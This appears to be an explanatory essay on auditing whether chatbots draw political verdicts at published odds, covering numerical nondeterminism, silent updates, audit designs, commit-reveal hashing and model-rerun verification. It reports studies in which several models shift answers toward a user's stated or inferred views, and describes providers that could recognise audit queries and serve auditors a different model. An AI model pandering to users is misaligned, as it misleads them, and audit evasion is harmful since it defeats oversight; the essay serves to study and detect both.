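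Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero because computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the text that follows. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying server load as the main cause. In its test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts. When the software added in the same order regardless of batch size, every run produced the same text, but more slowly, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

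A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed removes the randomness of sampling but not these numerical effects. For a verdict with clear 70/30 odds, these effects should rarely matter, because they can change the answer only when the random number falls very close to the dividing line between the two answers.

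Silent updates are a bigger problem for an audit that lasts several weeks. Vasilyev found three service changes in 30 days. Mistral moved the account to a new version of its app on 27 September, and from that day the chatbot gave milder scores with much less confidence, although a user would have noticed little more than a renamed option. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date and wrote longer comments. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out, and the app showed no sign of a change.

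A checker who spread 323 queries over that month might have averaged answers from two different systems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model has changed. The method searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model noticeably shifts the output, then repeats those prompts and watches for a shift. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's text. If the method detected a change, the checker would know to start the count again.

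### Telling chance from tailoring

To separate chance from tailoring, the checker repeats the question many times for each of several kinds of user. The variation within each group measures chance, and a difference between groups larger than chance would produce is evidence of tailoring. Suppose the AI answers yes to 140 of 200 simulated dog owners (70%) and 110 of 200 simulated fireworks sellers (55%). If both groups had the same odds of a yes, a gap of 15 points or more would occur in only about one in 500 such audits.

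The two groups must differ only in the characteristic under test. A checker who posed as dog owners when querying Mistral's chatbot before 27 September, and as fireworks sellers afterwards, could have mistaken the effect of an update for tailoring. Alternating between the two identities, or using them in random order, avoids this.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used this kind of design in 7,500 conversations with six systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political view in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each combination of system, topic and view had 50 conversations, and another 50 users revealed nothing. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards the user's view, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.

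Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of conversations with strongly conservative users and in almost none with other users. Timoneda could detect this because the study counted refusals as results. A checker who counted only yeses and noes would miss a system that answers some audiences more often than others but is equally likely to say yes to every audience when it answers.

Fifty conversations per group are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. If one group gets a yes 70% of the time, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate in the other group only if that rate is about 43% or less. A developer could therefore pass the test even if its AI said yes noticeably more often to one audience than to another.

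*AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users who held various political views but never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok still moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

Leaving out any description of the user does not make an audit neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions and changed only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker said nothing, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to 14–43%. When asked who was likely to be asking the questions that came with no description, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

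A checker who sends bare survey questions may learn only how often the chatbot gives each answer to checkers. To learn what other users hear, such as dog owners or fireworks sellers, the checker has to write as they would. If the answer rates differ between those groups, that would refute a developer's claim to draw from one fixed distribution for everyone.

### What one logged reply can prove

Suppose Ben complains that the chatbot told him the ban was a bad idea, and attaches a log of the conversation. The developer can answer that 30% of replies are supposed to say so. Ben's log can't show whether the developer is keeping that promise, because the chatbot could give either verdict in both cases.

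The log provides some evidence, but it is weak. If Ben suspects that the chatbot always says no, the reply he received makes that suspicion about 3.3 times (1/0.3) as likely relative to the promised odds. If he suspects that the developer changed the odds to 50/50, the factor is about 1.7 (0.5/0.3). A single reply could disprove compliance only if it contained an answer that the developer had promised never to give.

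Collecting complaints doesn't solve the problem, because people mostly complain about verdicts they dislike. Suppose 1,000 users mirror the town's opinions, and each gets a verdict at the promised 70/30 odds. About 210 supporters of the ban will get a no, and about 210 opponents will get a yes. If one in ten of these disappointed users complains, a regulator will receive about 21 complaints in each direction and might conclude that the chatbot was tossing a fair coin.

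A complete log, or a random sample from one, would be much more useful. If the odds of a yes are 70%, 1,000 replies should contain between 672 and 728 yeses 95% of the time, so 640 would be strong evidence of a broken promise. The regulator could act on that pattern, but it still couldn't tell Ben whether his own "no" came from a fair draw, a software fault or something he had mentioned about his job. He would need a record of the draw itself to find out.

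### Publishing the odds and recording the draw

If the developer doesn't publish a target distribution, an outside checker has no claim to test. If it publishes the 70/30 odds, the survey behind them and the date of every change, a checker can test whether the odds match the survey and whether the replies match the odds. The checker must still trust that the system treats ordinary users' queries the same way as the audit's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send them to the model it claims to use, while serving other users a different model.

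If separate software makes the draw, the developer can also log the random number behind each verdict. Ben's record might show that the number was 0.83, which is above 0.7 and therefore means no. He can check that the verdict follows from the number, but not how the developer chose the number. A developer who wanted to tell him no could generate numbers until one produced that answer and log only the last.

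A commitment made in advance prevents this. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse or match with a different text. Before the month starts, the developer chooses a secret number and publishes its fingerprint, along with the table of odds. When Ben asks his question, his device adds a random number of its own. The software hashes the two numbers together and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, which decides the verdict. At the end of the month, the developer reveals the secret number, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and recompute Ben's draw.

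The developer commits to the secret before receiving Ben's number, and Ben chooses his number without knowing the secret, so neither can control which answer Ben gets. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses a similar order of events to check the work of computers in a shared network. The computers first commit to their results, and a public seed calculated from all the commitments then decides which results to check, so no participant can predict which ones will be checked.

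Such a record would let Ben verify that the system drew his verdict at the published odds. He would still have to trust the developer not to discard unwelcome results, for instance by showing an error message and inviting him to ask again. He also could not use the record to check whether the survey was well conducted, or whether the chatbot argued for his "no" as carefully as for Ana's "yes".

### Rerunning the model

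If the model makes the draw itself through its choice of tokens, a checker has to rerun the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that tolerates small rounding differences. Many systems pick a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. A checker with a trusted copy of the model and the same seed can recreate the noise and see which token should have been picked. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and when one did not, the method measured how far its score fell below that of the expected token.

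This test could detect within 300 tokens that a provider had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. For a small Llama model, a few thousand tokens revealed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, a change that would also slightly shift a 70/30 split between answers. Exact reproduction would be simpler still, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a tractable engineering problem, although it slows the service down.

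Honest developers could use such checks too. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that stopped the system from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. If a chatbot gave its verdict in its first word, such a fault would suppress the majority's answer.

The checker needs the seed as well as the model. Some methods instead compare records of the model's internal calculations, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and submit matching records. Those methods would therefore accept either a yes or a no. The checker also needs a trusted copy of the model, so anyone can check an open model, but only people the developer admits can check a closed one.

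Cryptographic proofs could remove that limit, because they show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model. They still take a great deal of computing time. According to an estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the time by proving randomly chosen parts of the computation. For the small model TinyLlama, checking two fixed parts and five chosen at random from 45 candidates took 22% of the time of a full proof. If only one of the 45 were false, this check would catch it just 11% of the time.

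*IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses the problem of providers recognising their auditors. The provider commits publicly to one model and attaches to every reply a commitment to the token scores behind it. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, collects replies, and only then reveals its identity and demands a proof. By then the provider can't change what it did. The scores would show how likely a yes was, but the auditor would still need the seed to check that the pick was random.

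### Showing many replies at once

Ben is unlikely to recompute a hash, so a developer might show users the variation directly. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool that displays many replies to one prompt as paths through a graph, merging the words they share. Before building it, the team interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT to find rare behaviour. Another complained that a single output from one model could equally have come from a different one. Ben has the same difficulty with his log.

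In three online studies with 40 to 47 participants each, people were better at judging which of two sets of replies was more diverse when they used the graph than when they used a plain list. The list worked better for finding specific differences and for understanding a single set, and most participants wanted both the graph and the list.

If a question has only two possible answers, a user could simply count the replies. Twenty replies are enough to estimate a 70% rate to within about 20 points, so a user who saw 14 yeses and six noes would know that the answer varies but not the exact odds. She would also have to trust that the replies shown came from the same system and settings as ordinary chats, and that nobody had selected them.

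### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The two companies' published policies suggest that they don't draw their models' verdicts at random. According to Timoneda, the July 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, had sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". An earlier version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, described the aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". That aim is closer to Overton pluralism than to a random draw.

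OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five questions per topic written from different political positions. Another model grades the replies for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side where several views are legitimate. A flat yes to Ana and a flat no to Ben could therefore both count as biased, even if the chatbot's random draws exactly matched the split of opinion in the town. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use show any sign of political bias.

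Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic has instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to be able to describe opposing views in terms their holders would accept. Anthropic's evaluation uses pairs of prompts with opposite political leanings and scores how evenly the model treats them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company's admission that there is "no consensus on how to measure" political bias. Anthropic also concedes in *Claude's constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

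Neither evaluation, as published, sets a standard for how consistently a chatbot should answer the same prompt. OpenAI varies the political slant of the question, and Anthropic compares replies to two different prompts, so a chatbot could do well on average even if its answers to one prompt varied. Timoneda adds that neither company's document explains how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Brookings criticises both companies for revealing too little for outsiders to know how they developed the tests or whether anyone has audited them.

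None of these audits or company documents describes a deployed assistant that deliberately draws its opinions from a population. The closest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the Brookings researchers insisted on an answer, it sometimes responded that it was choosing an option arbitrarily, but it did not claim to represent anyone's views. A model's explanation of its choice is also weak evidence of the process that produced it.

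The repeat audits are evidence against a hidden draw in the systems they tested. A chatbot that drew its verdicts from a public split 90/10 would contradict itself in 18% of pairs of answers. Americans are split far more evenly than that on many presidential actions, yet the chatbots in Vasilyev's audit reversed the sign of their scores in less than 4% of same-day pairs. That audit covered only five configurations and asked about long-term effects rather than personal opinions. A smaller company could also build an assistant that draws its verdicts this way on someone else's model. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that developers who use its models can override most of the default guidelines.
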